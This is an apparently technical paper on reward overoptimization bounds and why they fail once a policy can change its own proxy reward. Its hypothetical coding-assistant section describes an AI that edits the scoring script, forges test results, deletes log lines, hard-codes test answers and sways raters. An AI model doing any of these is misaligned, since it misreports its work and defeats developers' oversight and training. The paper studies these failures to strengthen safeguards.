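# Reward overoptimization bounds when a policy can influence its own reward

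## Reward models, true reward and the assumption of a fixed proxy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is the rule (in practice usually a neural network) that picks an action in each situation. A reward function scores the policy's behaviour, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. For most of what people want from an AI system, such as helpful answers or well-made software, nobody knows how to write down the right reward function, so designers train on a proxy reward that only partly matches what they want. If training optimizes the proxy hard enough, the score keeps rising while the behaviour designers wanted stops improving or gets worse. This is called reward overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

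Researchers have measured overoptimization in experiments and have proved mathematical limits, or bounds, on how far true performance can fall behind the proxy, given how far training has moved the policy. Both kinds of work assume the proxy is fixed. A policy that can edit files, write to logs or sway the people who grade it may be able to change the proxy, and then it is unclear what the bounds limit.

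### How RLHF produces a reward

The best-known source of proxy rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting language models to human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The pipeline starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate human demonstrations, which serves as the reference policy, the policy before optimization. Three stages follow.

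In the first stage, the model writes several responses to one prompt and a human labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

In the second stage the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a labeller prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between two scores:

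$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y'))\big)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\succ$ stands for the labeller's preference, and $\hat r$ is the reward model, where the hat marks it as an estimate. If the difference in scores is zero, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 raises the chance for $y$ to about 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which proposed learning a reward in this way, compares the scores to Elo points in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Fitting the model means finding the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as likely as possible.

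In the third stage the training algorithm searches for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

The first term is the average proxy score over prompts $x$ from a fixed distribution $D$ and responses $y$ from $\pi$. The second term penalizes $\pi$ for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It measures the difference between the two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\,(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over $\pi$'s own responses. The divergence is zero if the two policies agree, and it grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rarely gives. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

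Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to mitigate overoptimization. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the reward model has learned from the reference policy's responses, so the further $\pi$ moves from them, the more often $\hat r$ scores text unlike anything in its training data.

### The overoptimization curve

The true reward $r(x,y)$ is the quantity that the designers want to maximise, and nobody observes it during training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference $r - \hat r$ the proxy gap, and they find the same gap in rewards that involve no human judgement. For example, a unit test (a small program that checks whether a piece of code returns the right output) covers only a checkable end result, so a policy can pass it while doing the job badly.

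Because $r$ cannot be observed, measuring overoptimization requires a substitute for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked both scores, using reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

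The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, reached a peak and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and with the initial policy's gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, and $b$, which controls the decline, decreases smoothly as the proxy model gets larger. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a gold score of $a^2/4b$ and loses all of that gain by twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), before extending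 the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, where the formula still held.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given divergence, but not the gold score. For the gold score, it had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from selecting on noise, because the highest of many noisy scores is high partly by luck. Simple independent noise would slow the gold score's rise but could not make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

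In these experiments, the gold model and every proxy stayed frozen while the policy trained, so the policies could find the proxy's errors but could not create new ones. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, because the models of 2022 were too weak to do that. They cautioned that the scaling laws might break down once models became strong enough.

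Later work has extended the curve to other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold score grows slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. They remark that earlier research often takes the proxy as exogenous, meaning determined outside the analysis. In their own model, the proxy's quality depends on the amount of data, but all the data are collected before the policy makes its choice. They leave adaptive collection of preferences to future work.

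### One function for every policy

The fixed-proxy assumption is that the proxy reward is the same function whatever policy is in training. In symbols, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\hat r(x,y)$ and not $\hat r_\pi(x,y)$:

$$\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

A policy can still change the score it receives by choosing a different $y$, but it cannot change the score that a given $y$ would receive.

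In a single round of RLHF on plain text the assumption holds by construction. The environment that Ouyang and colleagues used presents a prompt, takes one response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The assumption also keeps the mathematics simple. With $\hat r$ fixed, the objective $J$ has an explicit maximiser,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

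which is the reference policy reweighted towards high scores. Aouad and colleagues use this form as an idealised version of reinforcement learning in some of their experiments. With $\hat r_\pi$ in place of $\hat r$, the right-hand side depends on the very policy it should determine. Even a policy that satisfies the equation need not be the best one, because the derivation leaves out whatever the policy could gain by changing $\hat r$.

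Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, mention the assumption of a fixed proxy in their first sentence and then drop it. They write the reward model's parameters as $\phi^*(\theta)$, a function of the policy's parameters $\theta$, because developers often retrain the reward model on the latest policy's outputs. Even for InstructGPT, some of the comparisons used to train the reward model came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

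A reward that changes over time is a milder problem than one whose changes depend on the policy. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that a learned reward function may be non-stationary because training keeps updating it. If the updates came from data that no policy could affect, $\hat r$ would still change, but every policy would face the same sequence of reward functions.

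### A coding assistant within reach of its own reward

A hypothetical example is a coding assistant, a language model that works inside a company's software project and can run commands and edit files. Its reward for a task combines the share of the project's tests that pass with a score from a reward model trained on users' ratings. The developers also log every session and later grade a sample of the logs. The true reward is software that works and does what the user asked for. The example is plausible because Wang and colleagues list tests, logs, tools and observation channels among the things that policies exploit, and they classify rewriting tests under agentic coding.

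The nearest target is the scoring code, a script that runs the tests, counts the passes and returns a number. An assistant with write access to the script can delete the tests that fail or make the script return full marks. The same program then gets a different score than it would have before the edit, so $\hat r$ itself has changed. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) give a partly real parallel in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player execute arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to raise the score directly.

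Suppose the developers lock the script and the tests. The script still needs input, such as a results file, and the assistant can write that file itself with every test marked as a pass. The script then applies its usual rule to a false report. The reward is still the same function of the report, but its relation to the actual program has changed. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at the destination and stops driving.

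The logs matter because some of the grading happens later, and someone who grades a session a week afterwards has only the log to go on. An assistant that deletes the line showing it switched off a test changes the evidence that grader will use. If the grade is used only to score that session, this is the same as the case of the forged results file, except that the grading is delayed. If the developers also train the next reward model on the graded logs, the deletion affects that model too.

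The assistant can influence its raters without any file access, because it talks every day with the users whose ratings will train the next reward model. It can present a partial fix as complete, or persuade users over some weeks that error handling is clutter. The next reward model then learns from ratings based on false beliefs or altered standards. Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for undesirable influence on how a reward function learns. They also mention the hypothesis that existing social media algorithms sway their users' emotions to get more likes.

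### Gaming and tampering

The assistant also has an easier way to score well. It reads the tests, sees that they call a function on five inputs, and writes a function that returns five stored answers. Every test passes, the script is intact, the results file is accurate and the log is complete. The assistant has exploited a flaw in the reward function, which is called gaming. All the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured is gaming. Everitt and colleagues reserve the term "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and they exclude gaming a reward function.

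Developers can counter stored answers by writing more tests and hiding them. More tests don't help if the assistant rewrites the scorer, because the rewritten scorer need not run them.

The line between gaming and tampering is not sharp. Everitt and colleagues count input tampering as a kind of gaming, in which the reward function is intact but receives false input. They also point out that describing an environment's states and actions does not determine which events are tampering. Someone must also specify which part of the environment is the reward function and what conditions the designers rely on. For example, editing tests is not tampering if a user has asked for outdated tests to be rewritten.

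Ratings are the most awkward case because a policy can influence them in good ways as well as bad. A flattering summary that scores well with the current reward model is gaming, and once a user's rating of it enters the training data, it also changes the next reward model. But a clear explanation that teaches a user to spot bugs also changes that user's later ratings, for the better, and few people would call that tampering. The next $\hat r$ depends on the policy in both cases, so the fixed-proxy assumption can fail even for a policy that does nothing wrong.

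## Where the bounds need a fixed reward, and what is left without it

A bound on overoptimization starts from something designers can estimate before training, such as the proxy's error on responses from the reference policy, and derives a limit on the damage after training. The fixed-proxy assumption links the two. To see where it enters, let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $\hat V(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. Let $\epsilon(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)$ be the proxy's error on one response, which is positive where the proxy scores too high. Training raises $\hat V$, and the designers want to know how much of the rise is real. Call the part that is not real the excess gain:

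$$G(\pi) = \big[\hat V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] - \big[V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\epsilon] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\epsilon]$$

If the proxy reward rises by 1 and $G$ is at most 0.4, the true reward has risen by at least 0.6. The right-hand side averages a single function, $\epsilon$, over two distributions. Bounding $G$ therefore only requires limiting how much the average of $\epsilon$ can differ between them, which standard statistical inequalities can do.

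### The KL bound

The error is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, with parameter $\sigma^2$, if for every number $\lambda$

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(\lambda(\epsilon - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\epsilon])\big)\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\sigma^2$$

Roughly, this means that extreme errors are as rare as they would be in a normal distribution. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a limit on how far the average of a sub-Gaussian reward can move. The proof works for any sub-Gaussian function, and for the error it gives

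$$G(\pi) \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where the divergence is an average over prompts. The proof rests on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function $f$ and any $\lambda > 0$:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\exp(\lambda f)]$$

When $f$ is the error minus its reference average, the last term is at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $G \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2/2$. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}/\sigma$ minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound.

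For best-of-$n$ sampling, Mroueh shows that the divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ under mild conditions on the reward. With $n = 1{,}000$ this bound is 5.9 nats, so if the error has $\sigma = 0.2$, the excess gain is at most 0.69.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality applies the same $f$ to the trained policy's responses on the left and to the reference policy's responses on the right. Designers can estimate $\sigma$ by comparing proxy scores with careful human grades on reference responses, but that estimate limits the left side only if $f$ has not changed by the end of training. If training ends with a different proxy, the inequality still holds for the new proxy, but with a new $\sigma$ and a new average error on reference responses. Designers could not have measured either in advance, because that proxy did not exist yet.

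### The chi-squared bound

A second bound drops the condition on tails and needs only a finite variance. It measures distance by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{x,y} \frac{(\pi - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stand for the probabilities that each policy gives to a prompt and response together. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the average error under the reference policy. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so subtracting $\bar\epsilon$ changes nothing, and

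$$G(\pi) = \sum_{x,y} (\pi - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})(\epsilon - \bar\epsilon) = \sum_{x,y} \frac{\pi - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}} \cdot \sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,(\epsilon - \bar\epsilon) \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\epsilon)}$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the product of the two root sums of squares. It depends on the first step, which factors $\epsilon$ out of the difference $\pi\epsilon - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\epsilon$. If the two policies face different proxies, the difference is $\pi\epsilon_\pi - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which has no common factor, so the argument fails at the first step.

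The weaker condition gives a looser bound. By another of Mroueh's formulas, the chi-squared divergence for best-of-1,000 can be as large as 499. With an error variance of 0.04, the bound then allows an excess gain of 4.5, compared with 0.69 under the KL bound.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a version for agents that act over many steps. They replace response probabilities with the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$, which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. They also express the proxy's quality as its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward under the reference policy. With $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma_r$ for the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under that policy, their theorem is

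$$\frac{V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_r} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 4, the square root is 1.2, so the proxy reward must rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. The theorem also requires the reference policy to reach, with some probability, every state and action that the trained policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards, but no policy makes the right-hand side positive, so the theorem cannot guarantee true improvement for any policy.

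Their result also shows why the usual penalty on each action is a poor fit for agents. They prove that almost no penalty based only on action distributions can guarantee true improvement in general, because a slightly different action in one state can lead to very different states later. In a simulator of insulin dosing, the best penalty on action distributions left patients slightly worse off than the reference policy did, while a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures cut the loss by about a third. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers once.

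Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the same divergence, with an extra factor of one half, for policies trained on a preference dataset collected in advance. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}^2$ be the learned reward's mean squared error on differences in score between two reference responses. This error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ labelled pairs. When one response of each pair comes from a new policy instead, the average error is at most about $\sqrt{(1 + D_{\chi^2})\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}^2}$. Their algorithm, χPO, has no separate reward model and computes a score from the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so in one sense its proxy changes with every update of the policy. The guarantee still holds because the score is tied to preference labels and a true reward that stay fixed. That would no longer be the case if the policy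 could influence the labellers.

Later work has kept this setting. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to private and robust training on a preference dataset. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the correlation framework of Laidlaw and colleagues and keeps its single proxy function, which correlates with the true reward under the reference policy.

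### Early stopping

Instead of penalizing distance, designers can stop training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop from the geometry of occupancy measures. They list a policy's discounted visits to each state and action as a vector $\eta$, and list the reward for each state and action as another vector $\hat R$. The policy's return is the product $\eta \cdot \hat R$, which is linear in $\eta$. The proxy and the true reward are then two directions in one space, and the rule assumes that the angle between them is at most some $\theta$. (They first project both vectors onto the directions in which $\eta$ can vary.)

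Suppose training moves the policy from $A$ to $B$. Some true reward within the angle $\theta$ gets worse along the way exactly when

$$\frac{\hat V(B) - \hat V(A)}{\|\eta_B - \eta_A\|} < \sin\theta\;\|\hat R\|$$

The left-hand side is the proxy gain per unit of distance. A true reward falls along the step only if its direction is more than 90° from the step. Its direction is within $\theta$ of the proxy's, so the proxy's direction must be more than $90° - \theta$ from the step, which is the condition above. With $\theta = 30°$, designers should stop once the proxy climbs at less than half its steepest possible rate.

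In small simulated environments, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it is conservative and lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than $\theta$, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no rule.

This argument needs the same vector $\hat R$ at both ends of the step. If the policy changes the reward on the way, the measured gain is

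$$\eta_B\cdot\hat R_B - \eta_A\cdot\hat R_A = (\eta_B - \eta_A)\cdot\hat R_A + \eta_B\cdot(\hat R_B - \hat R_A)$$

and the last term has nothing to do with the slope. For example, let the threshold be 0.5 and the step have length 0.1. An honest gain of 0.04 gives a slope of 0.4, and training should stop. If tampering adds 0.02 to the score, the measured slope is 0.6 and training goes on. So tampering pushes the rule towards more optimization at the moment when stopping matters most.

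### Old error plus reward drift

The same regrouping works for all three bounds. Let $\hat r_0$ be the proxy as it stands before the policy has had any effect on it, with error $\epsilon_0 = \hat r_0 - r$, and let $\hat r_\pi$ be the proxy that scores the trained policy. Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r_0]$ gives

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\epsilon_0] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\epsilon_0]}_{\text{old error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r_\pi - \hat r_0]}_{\text{reward drift}}$$

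This is an identity, so it holds however the policy changes the proxy. The first part contains only the original proxy, so the KL and chi-squared bounds apply to it as before. The bounds don't limit the second part, the reward drift, which is the average amount by which the trained policy's responses score higher than they would have under the original proxy.

Drift can be helpful. If the developers retrain a reward model and it learns to give lower scores to the trained policy's mistakes, the drift is negative and cancels some of the old error. But when drift is large and positive, a rising score is poor evidence of improvement.

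Designers can sometimes measure drift directly by keeping a copy of the original proxy where the policy cannot reach it, scoring the trained policy's responses with both versions, and taking the difference. This works for an edited script or a retrained reward model. It doesn't work for a forged results file, because the original script would read the same forged file. Designers would have to rerun the tests on the actual program instead.

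The fixed-reward theorems can also help detect a change in the proxy. Mroueh's inequality, applied to the proxy score itself, limits how much the average score can rise under any training algorithm. If reference scores are sub-Gaussian with parameter 1 and the divergence is 2 nats, the average score can rise by at most 2 under a fixed proxy. A rise of 5 would mean either that the tails are heavier than assumed or that the proxy has changed. Karwowski and colleagues prove that when training follows the steepest path up a fixed reward, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. A late jump in that slope is therefore suspicious, although real training follows that path only roughly. Neither check detects drift in the proxy that is small enough to look like ordinary progress.

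### When small changes in the policy mean small drift

To restore a bound, designers need some limit on how strongly the proxy responds to the policy. The simplest one is a Lipschitz condition, which caps the change in an output at a constant times the change in the input. Suppose that for every prompt and response

$$|\hat r_\pi(x,y) - \hat r_0(x,y)| \le L\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

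Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event. It runs from 0 to 1, so $L$ is the most that any score could change even if the two policies had no response in common. The drift is an average of these differences, so it obeys the same limit, and Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, turns that into a limit in terms of the KL divergence. Together with the bound on the old error,

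$$G(\pi) \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})} + L\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$, $L = 1$ and a divergence of 2 nats, the old error contributes at most 0.4 and the drift at most 1. Both bounds grow with the square root of the divergence, so a KL penalty still limits the error and the drift.

The condition is plausible when the policy affects the proxy only through a large pool of training data. If 1% of the responses in the pool change and the labels are honest, a stable training method should produce nearly the same reward model. (Conditions of this kind also decide whether repeated retraining settles down.)

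It is not plausible for reward code, where one edit can change every later score. Suppose the coding assistant from the previous section could edit the scoring script so that every later session gets 10 extra points, and that training runs for 100,000 sessions. One version of the assistant makes the edit in one session out of a billion, and another in one out of 10,000. They behave identically otherwise, so the total variation distance between them is about 0.0001. Under the first version, the script almost certainly stays unedited throughout training. Under the second, the chance of that is about $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000. The score of an ordinary response therefore differs by nearly 10 between two policies that are 0.0001 apart, and $L$ has to be about 100,000. Longer training makes $L$ larger still, and a bound with an $L$ this large is true but too loose to be useful in practice.

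### A bound of 0.4 that tampering breaks

As a smaller example, suppose a team correctly measures the variance of the intact proxy's error as 0.04 on the reference policy's sessions, and the trained policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy as 4. The bound on the excess gain is then $\sqrt{0.04 \times 4} = 0.4$.

Now suppose the policy can tamper with the script during a session, the script is restored afterwards, and tampering adds 10 points to the score. The reference policy tampers with probability 0.001 and the trained policy with probability 0.05. Tampering then adds $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$ to the trained policy's average score and 0.01 to the reference policy's. The difference, 0.49, is by itself more than the bound allows for the total excess gain. Measuring the divergence would not reveal the tampering either, because moving from 0.001 to 0.05 uses up only 2.4 of the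 4.

An audit of the reference policy would probably not help. If the team inspected 500 reference sessions closely enough to recognise any tampering, the chance of finding none would be $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$. They would need to inspect about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

### Putting the reward code into the state

Someone who wants to defend the original theorems can reply that the proxy in this example never changes at all. The script is a file, and the file is part of the computer's state. If the state includes the script, the results file and everything else the assistant can touch, then the rule "run whatever code is there on whatever input is there" is one fixed function of that state. (Everitt and colleagues' formal model, the subject of the next section, also puts the reward function into the state.)

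The reply is correct, and the theorem holds in the larger state. Tampering there adds another error under the reference policy, with variance $10^2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.1$. If this error is uncorrelated with the others, the total variance is 0.14 and the bound becomes $\sqrt{0.14 \times 4} \approx 0.75$, which exceeds the 0.49 from tampering.

This approach has some experimental support. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. This is a simple case of input tampering. Trained on the proxy alone, the robot earned a median true reward of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the reference policy. With a chi-squared penalty on states and actions, it earned 9.17. The robot's position was part of the state, so the penalty could apply to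 time spent in the sprinkler.

The larger state still leaves the two numbers in the bound unknown. The variance now depends on sessions that the reference policy produces once in a thousand. If an audit misses them, the estimated variance is 0.04 and the bound is 0.4, as before. If an audit of 500 sessions happens to include one, the estimated variance is near 0.24 and the bound is near 0.98.

When the reference policy tampers more rarely, the divergence becomes the problem. If it tampers once in a million sessions and the trained policy still tampers in 5% of them, the variance barely changes, but the divergence is at least 2,500 and the bound is about 10. The bound holds, but it is about 20 times the trained policy's actual gain from tampering, which is 0.5. Designers of a language model would notice the large divergence, because they can compute both policies' probabilities for any response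 the trained model writes. They have no such formula for the probabilities of environment states. Laidlaw and colleagues instead estimate the divergence by training a second network to tell the two policies' states apart, which depends on samples from the reference policy. If the reference policy never tampers, the divergence is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

Edits that last beyond one session make the problem harder, because the state then has to include the whole history of training, with every change to the script, the logs and the raters' opinions. Each sample from the reference policy is one complete history, so an audit of 500 samples would mean running the whole process 500 times, when developers usually run it once.

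### What a KL penalty still does

A penalty on divergence keeps some of its force even when it proves nothing about the true reward, because it charges the policy for doing what the reference policy rarely does. When tampering affects only the session in which it happens, the total score is a fixed function of the session, and the explicit maximiser from the previous section applies. Let the reference policy tamper with probability $p_0$, let tampering raise the score by $g$, and let sessions with and without tampering be equal otherwise. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ tampers with a probability $p$ given by

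$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp(g/\beta)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p_0$ equal to one in a million, the probability of tampering reaches one half when $g = 0.1 \times \log(999{,}999) \approx 1.38$. The penalty keeps tampering to about 1 session in 7,000 at a gain of 0.5 and about 2% of sessions at a gain of 1, but at a gain of 1.8 the policy tampers in more than 98% of sessions.

Making tampering a thousand times rarer in the reference policy, from one in a million to one in a billion, only moves the halfway point from 1.38 to 2.07, because only the logarithm of $p_0$ matters. At one in a million, designers would have to raise $\beta$ to about 0.72 to hold the probability of the 10-point edit to one half, and a penalty that strong would also hold back honest improvement. The formula describes the best policy under the objective, though, and training may not find it. A policy that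 starts at one in a million will probably not try the edit in 100,000 sessions.

A chi-squared penalty restrains rare behaviour much more than a KL penalty does. With the definition of Huang and colleagues and the same coefficient, a gain of 1.38 raises the probability of tampering only to about 15 in a million, and raising it to one half takes a gain of about 50,000. They show the same contrast with a fixed proxy, using an example in which two responses are so rare under the reference policy that the preference data may well contain neither. The learned reward can then score the bad response as if it were the good one. Unless the KL penalty is strong, the policy puts far too much probability on the bad response, and a strong penalty reduces performance too much. χPO keeps that probability small at moderate settings. But the chi-squared penalty restrains an excellent answer that the reference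 policy rarely gives just as it restrains tampering, and a policy that edits the reward script can make it return 50,000 as easily as 10.

The calculation also changes if the edit persists. After one successful edit, every later response gets the bonus and tampering again adds nothing, so the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference. Training can end with a divergence close to zero and every score 10 points too high, so no function of the final divergence could bound the error in the scores.

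### Heavy tails, where KL control fails with a fixed proxy

KL control can fail even when the proxy is fixed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxies whose error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target proxy reward and any positive KL budget, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under such policies is no higher than under the reference policy in the limit as the KL divergence goes to zero.

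Their construction raises the probability of a score above $t$ to $c/t$, which adds about $c$ to the average, and then lets $t$ grow. Suppose the reference policy exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and $c = 5$. The KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.04 nats at $t = 1{,}000$ and about 0.00007 nats at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, yet the average rises by about 5 in both cases. If the reference probability fell like $e^{-t}$, the divergence would approach 5 nats instead of zero. This is why the KL bound needs the sub-Gaussian condition.

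The result shows only that such policies exist, and reinforcement learning may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary penalized objective increases the reward and the divergence together. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without bound as the penalty weakens. They doubt that real errors are independent in this way.

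Kwa and colleagues' measurements of existing reward models were reassuring. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these in 1% of its responses would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Those results concern the scores of intact networks. A script that returns whatever number the policy writes into it has no such limit, so small amounts of tampering can produce enormous gains with little KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, but against tampering this works only if the policy cannot change the code that enforces the bound.

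## Tampering with the reward code or its inputs: the formal model

The bounds in the previous section leave out reward drift, the part of the score that a policy gains by changing its proxy. Whether a policy has a reason to cause drift depends on what its actions can affect and what determines its reward. Everitt and colleagues (2019, revised 2021) model both with causal diagrams. They treat the reward function and its input as separate targets for tampering.

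### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it maximises, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means one variable can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent knows the value of the variable where the arrow starts when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop, so following them forwards from a decision shows what it might affect.

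In an ordinary task, the agent's action affects the reward through the next state. If the agent can also change the reward function's parameters, its action can affect the reward through them too. The agent might raise its reward along either path.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the exact definition of an incentive to control a variable $X$. Let $U$ be the agent's total utility and $\mathrm{pa}$ what it observes before deciding. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility it would get if $X$ took the value that some decision $d$ would give it, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

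$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}]$$

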